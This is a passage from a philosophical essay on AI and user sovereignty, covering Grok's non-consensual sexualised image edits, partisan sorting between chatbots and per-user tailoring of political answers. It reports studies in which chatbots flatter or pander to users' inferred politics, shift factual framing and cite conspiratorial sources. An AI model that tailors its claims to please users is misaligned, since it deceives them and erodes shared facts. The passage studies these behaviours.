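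Mill's harm principle settles the clearest of these cases, because a fake nude of a real woman directly harms somebody who never agreed to it. The European Union cites harm to dignity and privacy, and lasting psychological damage. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, add a "silencing effect" that limits women's participation in democratic life. Asato's case suggests how this could work, since the images followed her criticism of the company.

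The woman depicted in an edited image can't protect herself with the tools that user sovereignty offers. If she has a Grok account, its settings don't affect what Grok does for a stranger who has her photograph. She could leave X in protest, but that wouldn't remove the picture. She can't cancel the stranger's subscription, and she has no contract with xAI that covers his request.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people use an image editor with no limits, and each values it at €3 a month more than one that refuses to undress people. One of them makes a fake nude of a colleague, Anna, and sends it round the office. Suppose also that compensating her for the harm would take €50,000, if money could do so at all. The users' combined gain that month is €30,000, which is less than Anna's loss.

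The company would have evidence only of the gain. Its users would renew and give it high scores in a satisfaction survey, and a rival that added limits might lose customers to it. None of these figures would include Anna, who isn't a customer and so has no business to withdraw. Economists call a harm of this kind an externality. More competition doesn't remove it and may make it worse, since each company has to match whatever its rivals' customers enjoy.

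If the editor had 100,000 users, their gains would total €300,000 and easily exceed Anna's loss, so someone who simply added up the figures would approve of the unlimited editor. The harm principle leads to a different conclusion, because a crowd's amusement doesn't give it authority over her. As a utilitarian, Mill would have to argue that a firm rule against such treatment does more good in the long run. I think most people would be more confident in the rule than in that argument for it.

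X's numbers may have looked like those of the imaginary company. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in X's history and didn't mention the images. We don't know how much of that engagement the images caused, but engagement figures don't distinguish people who enjoyed them from people who were horrified, or from the women asking Grok to delete them.

X tightened its rules within two weeks, which defenders of the market could cite in reply, but by then governments were investigating and victims were protesting all over the world. A company has much less reason to act when the only victim is someone like Anna, whom nobody has heard of.

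None of this refutes the moral premise of user sovereignty, that each person has authority over their own affairs. Anna can rely on the same premise, since under the European rule the same image is lawful if the person depicted explicitly consents. But the case does mean that some limits on an AI must get their authority from somewhere other than its users, even if every user would vote to remove them.

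### Harder cases

Few people would defend the man who edited Anna's photo to undress her. It is harder to say what an AI should do when a user wants help with a post accusing a builder of fraud. The post may save the neighbours a lot of money if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the post is defamatory and could ruin the builder. The AI usually can't check which is the case, and the request could be identical in both.

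Whether a message is harassment depends on what has already happened. A polite message to a former girlfriend is harmless in most circumstances, but not if it is the thirtieth and she has asked the sender to stop. An AI can't detect this from the latest draft alone. It might if it kept a record of every conversation, but the user would then have less privacy.

Offensive fiction raises the question of whether anyone is harmed at all. A novel that mocks a prophet may distress millions of believers, but Mill refused to count distress at other people's opinions or way of life as an injury, because that would let any majority forbid whatever it disliked. The swastika bikini picture also caused distress, but it used a photograph of a particular survivor to degrade that person. Liberals have good reason to protect the novel, but I can see none for protecting the picture. A novel with a vicious and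 recognisable portrait of the author's ex-wife falls somewhere between the two.

The user's authority over their own life is strongest when they ask for advice. Suppose a man asks whether he can stop visiting his frail father, and an assistant he has set to take his side tells him to put himself first. His time is his own, but his father may go without proper meals. Mill thought that people can harm others by failing to act, though he wanted society to be more cautious about compelling them to help. In trials by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to apologise, which also suggests that agreeable advice can harm someone outside the conversation. It would be absurd for the assistant to refuse to discuss the visits, but it could ask who else will look in on the father and then leave the decision to the son.

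The European ban applies to AI systems that make such images, even if a provider's customers never show them to anyone. Somebody can still steal or leak a private fake, and many people would feel wronged to learn that one existed, although a defender of those customers might compare the images to daydreams. Philosophers have long disputed whether a wrong that its victim never discovers counts as a harm, and Mill's principle doesn't resolve the question.

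Users can't each decide for themselves what counts as harm, because a man who thought it was a harmless joke to undress a colleague in an edited photo would then face no limit. Letting the affected party define harm would be no better, because a restaurant could then veto a bad review. The definition has to be the same for both parties, so neither can have sole authority over it.

Somebody therefore has to write a public definition, and the bikini pictures show how much its wording matters. X's rule covered more of these pictures than the European one, but X wrote it alone, under pressure, and applied it to only one of the places where people could use Grok. The European definition may well be too narrow. But a woman who thinks so can vote and ask her representatives to change it, even though she has no vote as a customer. Hutt left the same role to citizens in his account of consumer sovereignty.

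### Punishing the user and leaving the tool alone

Camera makers don't have to prevent people from taking voyeuristic photographs. The law punishes the photographer, and hardly anyone wants a camera that inspects each picture first. Hartford, who makes uncensored models, takes this view of AI, and X initially said something similar. In early January, X warned through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

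This argument is serious because a court can find out whether the woman in the picture consented and whether the builder really was a fraud, while an AI has to guess from a photograph and a few words. Punishment also falls on people who have done something wrong, whereas a built-in limit applies to everyone.

But Grok did much more than a camera does. A voyeur with a camera has to get near someone who is undressed, while Grok could invent an undressed image from an ordinary photograph. It also ran on xAI's computers and published the results from its own account, which made xAI more like a printer and publisher than a camera maker.

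The scale of the abuse also makes it hard to punish. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the Center's estimate at about 190 sexualised images a minute. If only one in a hundred broke the criminal law, police would have had 30,000 cases from 11 days. A limit in the model can apply to every request, and checking another million requests adds little cost.

Punishment is also slow. Asato was still trying to get an order against xAI months after the images appeared, and people can copy a picture in seconds. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes McNamara, who complained that victims had been "left to seek a remedy" after discovering an image and said the ban would stop such images "at source". That is too optimistic, because determined users get around filters. Still, preventing most of the images would do more for the victims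 than convicting a few of the people who requested them.

Both sides tend to understate how much traceability varies. On X, users often made their requests in public, which should have made it easier to identify the accounts, though not always the people behind them or their countries. With a private app, the company may have the only record. With an open-weight model on a personal computer, there may be no record, and the owner can also remove the built-in limits. The European regulation takes some account of this, since its rules depend on what people can do without significant technical modification and what measures are reasonable for an open release.

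The main weakness of built-in limits is that they block some innocent requests. Patients, artists and shops that let customers try on clothes virtually can have good reasons to make images of bodies, and the European ban has exceptions for many of them, but a filter may not recognise these exceptions. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 editing requests are abusive, and a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 999 innocent requests, more than ten for each abusive one it caught. That may still be worth it, because most of the innocent users lose a few minutes or go to a specialist service that checks consent, while a victim may never be able to stop the picture circulating. During the surge on X, when around half of Grok's images were sexual, a filter would have blocked far fewer innocent requests for each abusive one it caught.

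A third possibility is to make the company pay. If the imaginary editor's owner had to compensate Anna, her €50,000 would come to €5 for each of its 10,000 users, more than the €3 that each of them gained from having no limits. The company would then have a commercial reason to add limits. Asato's claim for damages could have this effect on xAI if she wins. Companies might refuse too many requests, however, since people whose harmless requests are turned down rarely sue. The European standard of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards reduces that risk somewhat, because it doesn't require a provider to prevent every possible misuse.

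The same solution needn't apply to every kind of harm. Editing a photo to undress a real person causes severe harm that is hard to reverse, and the user's intent is usually clear from the request, so this is a good candidate for a limit that no user can change. An AI that refused to draft any accusation against a named person would protect some people from libel, but it would also fail tenants, patients and employees with true complaints. For defamation, it seems better for the AI to help write the post, perhaps with a reminder to check the facts, and leave the person accused to sue if it is false.

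## Partisan choice between chatbots and what it does to the models

A conservative who picks Grok because its politics suit him harms nobody in particular, and Mill would let him choose it. But user sovereignty also assumes that many such choices together don't damage public life. If Democrats and Republicans settle on different chatbots, and each chatbot learns from its users, the two groups' sources of political information could drift apart even if nobody wanted that. It's uncertain how many people this could affect. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollsters asked.

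Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, call this process the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It needs three conditions:

1. People's politics affect which model they choose.
2. Each model learns from its own audience's feedback, and the changes reach beyond the questions people gave feedback on.
3. The resulting differences between models affect which one people choose next.

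Any of these could fail. For example, people may care more about price or quality than about politics, or a company may train its model in a way that cancels out its audience's slant.

### Which chatbots partisans choose

In an earlier experiment on 1,884 Americans, Heseltine and four colleagues tested whether politics affects which chatbot people choose. Participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one when accurate answers would earn them money. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one, so paying for accuracy didn't eliminate it.

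About 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier. From the figures Törnberg and colleagues give, this works out to about 77% of those who saw the models' brand names and 65% of those who saw neutral labels. Brand names explain some of this loyalty but not most of it. People may simply have returned to a model they thought was good.

Behaviour outside the laboratory looks similar. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analysed 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to two chatbots, Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots were available on X, so the difference can't come only from who uses the site.

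The sorting was stronger when the bots were openly partisan. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking bots. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but one searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was also told to reflect its side's ideology. Participants saw examples of the outlets before choosing. The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning bot and the rest chose the left-leaning one.

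Most Americans who use chatbots haven't sorted themselves like this. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. The two models that divided partisans in Heseltine's experiment are therefore among the less popular ones. ChatGPT's audience also seems politically mixed. In *Who knows generative AI*, a survey by the market-research firm EMI Research Solutions, 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were familiar with ChatGPT, though familiarity isn't the same as use.

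### Training copies of a model on partisan feedback

Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated partisan feedback to test whether an audience can shift a model towards one party. They used Pew surveys showing how Democrats and Republicans answered each question. For each of 500 questions that divide the parties, the model wrote eight candidate answers. A simulated Democrat preferred the answer most popular with real Democrats and rejected the least popular, and a simulated Republican did the same for Republicans. One model in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which the PRISM-X researchers also used for their pooled model.

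The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions that also divide the parties. The two copies of a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral 7B. The researchers repeated the training five times with each model, and every time the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

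The training also changed some answers on subjects it had left out. The researchers removed one subject area at a time from the training, such as economic policy, and tested the copies on that area alone. The Qwen copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions, and the average difference followed party lines. Mistral showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's differences didn't always match the parties. If commercial models behave like Qwen, a user who rewards an answer about taxes may also be changing the model's answers about immigration without knowing it.

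These results depend on how hard the researchers trained the models. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some of the disagreement is random, because training the same model twice on the same kind of feedback can give slightly different results. The main experiment had no such pair for comparison.

The training experiment also used a deliberately strong contrast between the audiences. In a market with two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the 19.9-point gap in Heseltine's experiment would give each model an audience split about 60 to 40. That 20-point tilt is a quarter of the 80-point tilt in the training experiment. Openly partisan bots could come closer to 80 points. If liberals and conservatives were equally numerous and chose as they did in the fact-checking study, liberals would make up 71% of the left bot's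 partisan users, and conservatives 85% of the right bot's.

The simulated users were more partisan than real ones, since each wanted whatever was most popular in their party. Real Democrats disagree with one another, and they often use chatbots for recipes or code. Companies can also decide how much their models learn from feedback. According to Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, OpenAI said it would rely less on short-term feedback after it withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter people.

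### Simulating the whole loop

A single experiment can't show what happens when people choose, models learn and people choose again many times over. Törnberg and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 users and four models. Each user has a fixed political position *x* between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and most users are near −0.4 or 0.4. The models start close to the centre. In each round, every user picks a model, and a model at position *z* is less attractive the further it is from the user:

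attraction = −α × |x − z|

The constant α measures how much users care about political fit. Each model then moves according to the feedback from the users who picked it:

new z = z + η × (f − z) − λ × z

Here *f* is the average position in that feedback, η is how quickly the model learns, and λ is how strongly the company pulls it back towards the centre.

The researchers used Heseltine's experiment to estimate α. Picture two models, one a distance *d* to the left of centre and the other the same distance to the right. A typical Democrat is then 2d closer to the left model than to the right one, and chooses it with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−2αd)). A typical Republican chooses it with probability 1 − P. The gap between the parties is g = 2P − 1, which equals tanh(αd), so:

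α = atanh(g) / d

For the first task, g was 0.103. If *d*, the political distance that users perceive between models, is 0.10, then α = 0.1034/0.10 = 1.03, which means about 55% of each party picks the model on its own side. With the same *d*, the 19.9-point gap gives an α of 2.02. But nobody measured *d*. If it is 0.05, the same gaps give α values of 2.07 and 4.03, because users must care more about politics to react that strongly to a smaller difference.

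In the main simulation, which sets α at 4, small initial differences grow. A model that starts slightly to the left attracts more left-wing users, learns from them and moves further left. The models nearly always keep their original order, with a correlation of 0.974 between their starting and final positions. When the researchers shuffle the feedback so that each model learns from random users, most of the effect disappears, even though people still choose models by their politics.

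The choice of 4 for α matters a great deal. The average simulated user is about 0.41 from the centre, so a model that leads the average model by a small amount δ attracts an audience whose average position is shifted by about 0.41αδ. Each round adds η × 0.41αδ to the model's lead and subtracts (η + λ) × δ. In the main simulation η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, so the lead grows only if α is above 0.06/(0.05 × 0.41), or about 2.9. Of the four estimates of α, only 4.03 is above that.

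The spiral starts more easily if users tend to return to the same model, and Heseltine's participants often did. Törnberg and colleagues accept that their evidence fits both a market that fragments and one that doesn't. Their simulation is best read as a description of the conditions the spiral would require.

### Whether users respond to the differences

Nobody has directly tested whether the differences that feedback creates are large enough to affect what people choose. Törnberg and colleagues suggest offering people the two partisan copies without labels and seeing which they pick.

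The nearest evidence comes from Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes their finding that people, even many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people noticed, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them.

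So slant does affect which chatbots users say they would use. But the same result gives a company a reason to resist the spiral, because a company with a mostly Democratic audience could win Republican customers by making its model more neutral. The simulated models can't do this because they adapt only to their existing users. A company as large as OpenAI probably has more to gain from appealing to everybody, while a small rival may do better by pleasing one side.

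### Chatbots marketed to conservatives

If models easily took on their audiences' politics, chatbots marketed to conservatives should sound conservative by now. Four tests of whether they do have produced conflicting results.

Researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* In May 2026, the company Forum AI published a test of four chatbots on news questions (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026; News Times, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). The Washington Post then tested six models, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. In October, the research team Convovo told two models to recommend candidates in American elections, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026),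 an article on a Taiwanese news site.

| Test | Task | Grok | Other chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Two political quizzes | Further right than before on one, "establishment liberal" on the other | Gab's Arya far right; Truth Social's Truth Search on the left |
| Forum AI | Over 3,100 news questions | Biased answers mostly leaned right | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini: biased answers leaned left |
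| Washington Post | Political questions | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers | Same measure: GPT-5.5 80%, Arya 50%, Gemini 7% |
| Convovo | Name one candidate in each of 479 races | Republican in 92% of answers that named a major-party candidate | GPT-6.1 Sol: Democrat in 97% |

The Washington Post's most surprising result was for Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Only 3% of Arya's answers gave only right-leaning arguments. But Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* explains that each model had only 30 words to answer in, and that a reporter judged which way the answers leaned.

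In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that standard tests of political bias partly measure sycophancy, because models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. A model may therefore give more left-wing answers to someone who seems to be a left-leaning researcher than to someone who seems to be a conservative customer.

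The tests that put these models on the right also have weaknesses. Arya was the most conservative model in the Brookings quizzes but gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions. Convovo told the models not to hedge and used the developer interface, while the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Even through the developer interface, Grok refused about a quarter of the time. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused every time in 441 of the 479 races. Grok's 92% is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user sees, though it suggests that Grok and GPT can differ sharply when forced to choose.

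The evidence about what made Grok change is more direct. In July 2025, one of its replies to a user named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low fertility rates instead. Brookings attributes Grok's move to the right mostly to this kind of fine-tuning. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports similar differences between other companies' models. Truth Search, by contrast, runs on Perplexity's technology, and its owner seems to have changed little except the sources it cites.

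The known changes to Grok came from its owner, Elon Musk. Its audience may also have influenced it, but companies disclose little about how they use feedback. Conservatives who choose Grok for its politics may therefore only be choosing to have Musk set its values, which could differ from their own on trade or abortion.

### Partisan bots and shared facts

Even if chatbots split along party lines, their users may still agree on many facts. In another part of the fact-checking study, He and colleagues had 412 people use both bots. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, consulted a bot and rated it again. Trust rose by 0.93 points on average when the bot correctly called a headline true, and fell by 0.78 when it correctly called one false. These shifts largely held even when the bot was on the other side politically. The main exception was true headlines that didn't suit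 the participant's own side, where a politically distant bot raised trust by less.

This is encouraging, but the researchers gave both bots the same underlying model and required each to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes if it could. Commercial partisan chatbots don't have to consult a fact-checker. The left bot judged 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right bot 80% to 86%.

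People also believed the bots when the bots were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by about one point when a bot called it false. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, and in nearly 52% of Grok's. If those figures are typical, inaccuracy may contribute more than slant to partisans believing different facts. A company could reduce this danger by holding its models to a common standard of accuracy while letting users choose the models' politics. Customers may not demand such a standard, since Free Systems mentions research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their views even though those chatbots left them less informed.

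### Pooling everyone's feedback

Companies could also stop the spiral by training each model on feedback from a shared population, not just its own audience. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with an even smaller Qwen model, gradually replacing partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The two copies disagreed on 31.9% of unseen questions with no pooling, 16.9% with half the feedback pooled and 3.8% with all of it pooled. They ran each step only once, and another run with the same settings as the unpooled step gave 26.9%. So chance can probably move these figures by several points, but it can't plausibly explain the whole drop.

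Pooling within one company does not reduce differences between companies. Pooling across companies would require rivals to share data or agree on a common reference set, and they have commercial reasons not to do either. Törnberg and colleagues think governments may have to help by setting standards. Brookings suggests an easier step, which is for each company to recruit people with more varied politics and backgrounds to rate its model's answers.

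An advocate of user sovereignty could object that pooling takes control away from users. If the pool drew on every company's users in proportion to their numbers, it would contain between five and six ChatGPT users for each Grok user, by Pew Research Center's figures. Grok's users would then have very little influence over Grok.

But individual users never had much of that control. One person's rating among millions makes no noticeable difference, so a Democrat who uses Grok to write code gets whatever politics its other users have taught it. Letting a model follow its audience amounts to majority rule among its customers, and pooling counts more people's feedback. Pooling needn't affect deliberate customization, since a user who wants conservative arguments could still ask for them in the settings, even if everyone's feedback had shaped the default. Most users would probably not mind, since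 in PRISM-X people liked the pooled model almost as much as the one tuned to them.

A better objection is that pooling across companies would make their models more alike. In an article from Stanford's business school, Hall notes that if companies offered models with different politics, no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone and people would "feel less coerced". Steingrüber and Baum recommended a range of differently aligned AIs for much the same reason. If every company trained on the same pool, users who switched would find similar politics elsewhere, and the freedom to leave would matter less.

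Hall also asks whether it is good for people to have an AI that tells them only what they already believe. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, shares this worry and wants AI systems to stay neutral on lawful moral and political views. People who think democracy needs common ground have reason to agree. One compromise would be to pool the feedback that shapes general-purpose models and let companies sell openly partisan ones to people who ask for them. That would preserve variety and make it easier to meet Mill's condition that consent be undeceived, because customers would know what they were choosing.

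Somebody would still have to decide who belongs in the pool. A pool of users would over-represent the young, since 61% of Americans under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those over 65. A pool of all citizens would give a say to people who never use AI, which may be fair if its effects on public life reach them too. Giving the two parties equal weight would leave out people who support neither. Somebody would also have to decide when a minority's view should survive being outnumbered. Törnberg and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't settle these matters on the basis of engineering convenience or market share, and that the public needs a way to take part and to contest the result. That would leave the decision with citizens, who in Hutt's account have to agree politically on what to leave to purchasers.

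Even full pooling wouldn't guarantee that everyone gets the same answers, because one model can learn to answer Democrats and Republicans differently. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT did this to a small extent when its memory was on.

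## Political answers tailored to each user and the loss of common ground

People who use the same chatbot can still get different political answers from it, because it can adapt to each of them in private. In one way this is harder to deal with than people choosing different chatbots to match their politics. Someone who wants to know what the other side is reading can buy a rival newspaper or try Grok, but they can't log in to their neighbour's account. Tailoring political answers to each user is the hardest case for the assumption that private choices, added together, leave common life intact.

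### How far the answers move

Researchers can test for tailoring by telling a model who is asking. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, and compared their answers with those of each party's supporters. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When each question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. The equivalent introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

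The asymmetry arises partly because models that start on the left have little room to move further left. The models also seem to have treated anonymous questioners as wanting a Democratic answer. When the researchers asked which answer the questioner hoped to hear, the models picked the Democrats' favourite 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% after the progressive introduction and 19% after the conservative one.

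Because real users seldom state their party, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, in a cranky, curious or sympathetic tone. These simulated users argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. The researchers ran each combination of politics and tone 100 times. The abstract reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

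That range probably overstates what happens to ordinary people. The invented users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do, and Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound. The study also relied on the DeepSeek model's own judgment of when it had won an argument. Some of the views it defended were mild, such as that both parties should be able to trust elections, so a chatbot could agree without contradicting any facts.

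In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, using a design registered in advance. On abortion, each scripted user revealed a view over seven messages, asked "So should abortion be legal?", then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted any answer that took no position as a refusal, even if it set out both sides at length.

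| System | Answers that took no position | Average score of the rest, from conservative to liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Few answers, mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No answers |

The systems differed both in what they told users and in which users got a direct answer. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of those to everyone else. GPT-5.5 took a position with nearly every user, which fits poorly with OpenAI's default of political balance, though the users did press for a direct answer.

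Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, and all six systems moved towards the user's taste. This suggests that they could have done the same on abortion and that their developers' choices prevented it. Those choices can change without notice. In February 2026, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while in July Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. An audit that scored every refusal as neutral would have found little difference, because the average score fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

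### Facts, sources and words

Citizens who disagree about abortion can still share a public life, but that is harder if they don't share facts. Timoneda's audit found more reassuring results here. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it, and four of the six gave climate sceptics and believers almost identical answers. Gemma took no position in nearly half its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with climate science when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright.

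Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Grok nearly always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever asked. Elections were the exception. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a plain no in over 85% of conversations with centrists and liberals, but in only about 60% to 70% with the populist right. Right-wing populists more often got an answer that acknowledged "concerns" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. Both versions are accurate, but two neighbours who compared their answers might still disagree about how settled the question is.

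Tailoring can also affect which sources people see. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 midterm elections, always supplying the same ten search results for a given question. In some trials the model also received a one-line memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar scored the first three sources cited by subtracting the number of left-leaning sources from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by three. The Republican memory raised this score by 0.125, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in roughly every five answers. When the models were tested individually, the shift was statistically significant for only two of them. A Democratic memory had no reliable effect.

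All the models leaned left to begin with, and the one that moved most, GPT-6.1 Sol, went from −0.36 to about −0.12. Republicans therefore got a more balanced set of sources than a user the model had no memory of, rather than a conservative one. The effect was more worrying when the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing false or conspiratorial claims in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, though it didn't necessarily endorse the claims. OpenAI's models never cited such an article. Hagar ran the models in an open-source system, so commercial products may behave differently.

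Bisbee and colleagues examined 7,674 real political exchanges between members of the public and older versions of ChatGPT. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1, for liberal terms such as "undocumented worker", to +1, for conservative ones such as "illegal immigrant". When the user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher. Part of this may be ordinary politeness, since people also tend to adopt the terms of whoever they're talking to.

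### Tailoring that the user didn't request

User sovereignty doesn't justify all tailoring of political answers. An advocate can consistently want companies to allow tailoring that users ask for and to stop tailoring answers based on guesses from old chats.

The audits don't always separate the two. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" might be an introduction or a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that models probably treated it partly as a request. In Hagar's experiment, a memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. Most users who had stated that preference would presumably be pleased.

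The distinction is also hard to maintain inside a product. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up ChatGPT accounts with opposing views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They supplied these views through custom instructions or conversations that ChatGPT saved to memory, then asked eight questions about other subjects. The conservative accounts got more answers that mentioned the "economy" and "local" matters, and the liberal ones got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global" matters. Instructions and memory had similar effects. The study was small and the researchers interpreted the answers by hand, but it suggests that people who tell ChatGPT their view on guns may also be changing its answers on other subjects without realising it.

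Users can't easily discover that their political answers are tailored. Timoneda points out that the differences exist only across conversations, so a person who gets a balanced answer can't know that somebody else got a partisan one. Mill's condition of undeceived consent would require a company to at least disclose the tailoring.

Disclosure, such as a warning label, may not solve the whole problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well the user feels served, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. For example, it might praise tariffs to someone who hopes they work, whether the evidence is good or bad. A shrewd user can learn to ignore the praise but can't tell from it whether the evidence is good or bad, while a trusting user mistakes the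 praise for evidence. In the model, the distortion matters most when people's hopes and beliefs diverge, as with a supporter of tariffs who suspects that they raise prices. Nobody yet knows how closely commercial chatbots fit this model.

### Goods that exist only in common

Communitarian philosophers, who became prominent in the 1980s, would object even if users deliberately chose all the tailoring. They argued that liberalism starts from too solitary a picture of the person.

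Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, distinguished goods that people have to provide together but benefit from separately from goods that they can only enjoy together. A dam is the first kind, because no farmer could build it alone but it protects each farm separately. A conversation is the second kind. When two neighbours remark over the fence that it is a fine day, neither learns anything, but they are now enjoying the weather together. Taylor thought that a language and a culture of free debate are also goods of the second kind, and that we misdescribe them if we treat their value as a sum of benefits to individuals. In his essay "Atomism" (1979), he also argued that people learn to make free choices only in a society that values and practises them, so anyone who prizes their own freedom has reason to help sustain that society.

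Tailoring AI's political answers to each user raises a problem that goes further than the usual complaint about externalities. Suppose every citizen's assistant explains the national budget in the terms that citizen finds most natural. Each citizen may understand the budget better than before and rate the assistant highly. But at a public meeting, they spend the evening arguing about words, because one has learned to call a measure "relief" and another to call it a "giveaway". Surveys of individual users would not detect this loss of a shared vocabulary, which none of them intended.

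People can also weaken a public norm unintentionally, through choices they make for other reasons. Supporters of a losing candidate accept the result partly because they expect the other side to do the same when it loses. If millions of people each get a slightly more hedged answer about whether the last election was secure, that expectation could weaken.

Tailored recommendations can also leave people with fewer books in common. In the audit by Bisbee and colleagues, about two-thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the right-wing populist. But Americans had partisan vocabularies and reading lists long before chatbots, so ChatGPT may be reflecting an existing division. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a possible endpoint, "atomisation", in which communities of belief break up into isolated pairs of one human and one AI, each pair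 with its own standards of evidence. The audits found nothing close to this scenario.

Michael Sandel, an American philosopher, made a different objection. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), he criticised John Rawls's idea that the self is prior to its ends, meaning that a person can stand back from any attachment and decide whether to keep it. He argued that some attachments, such as those to a family, a people or a faith, partly make us who we are, and that we discover the obligations they bring more than we choose them.

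A settings page presents values as options, which fits the picture Sandel criticised. A woman deciding how to care for her frail father may be asking what a daughter owes, not what she prefers. She could write that duty into her assistant's instructions, but the assistant would then follow her own version of it, and she could delete the instruction after a bad week. It would be harder for her to change what her brother and her aunt think she owes. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) similarly argues that the signals companies use to train models leave out the sense that people's roles and obligations come from "membership in shared life".

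### Citizens and consumers

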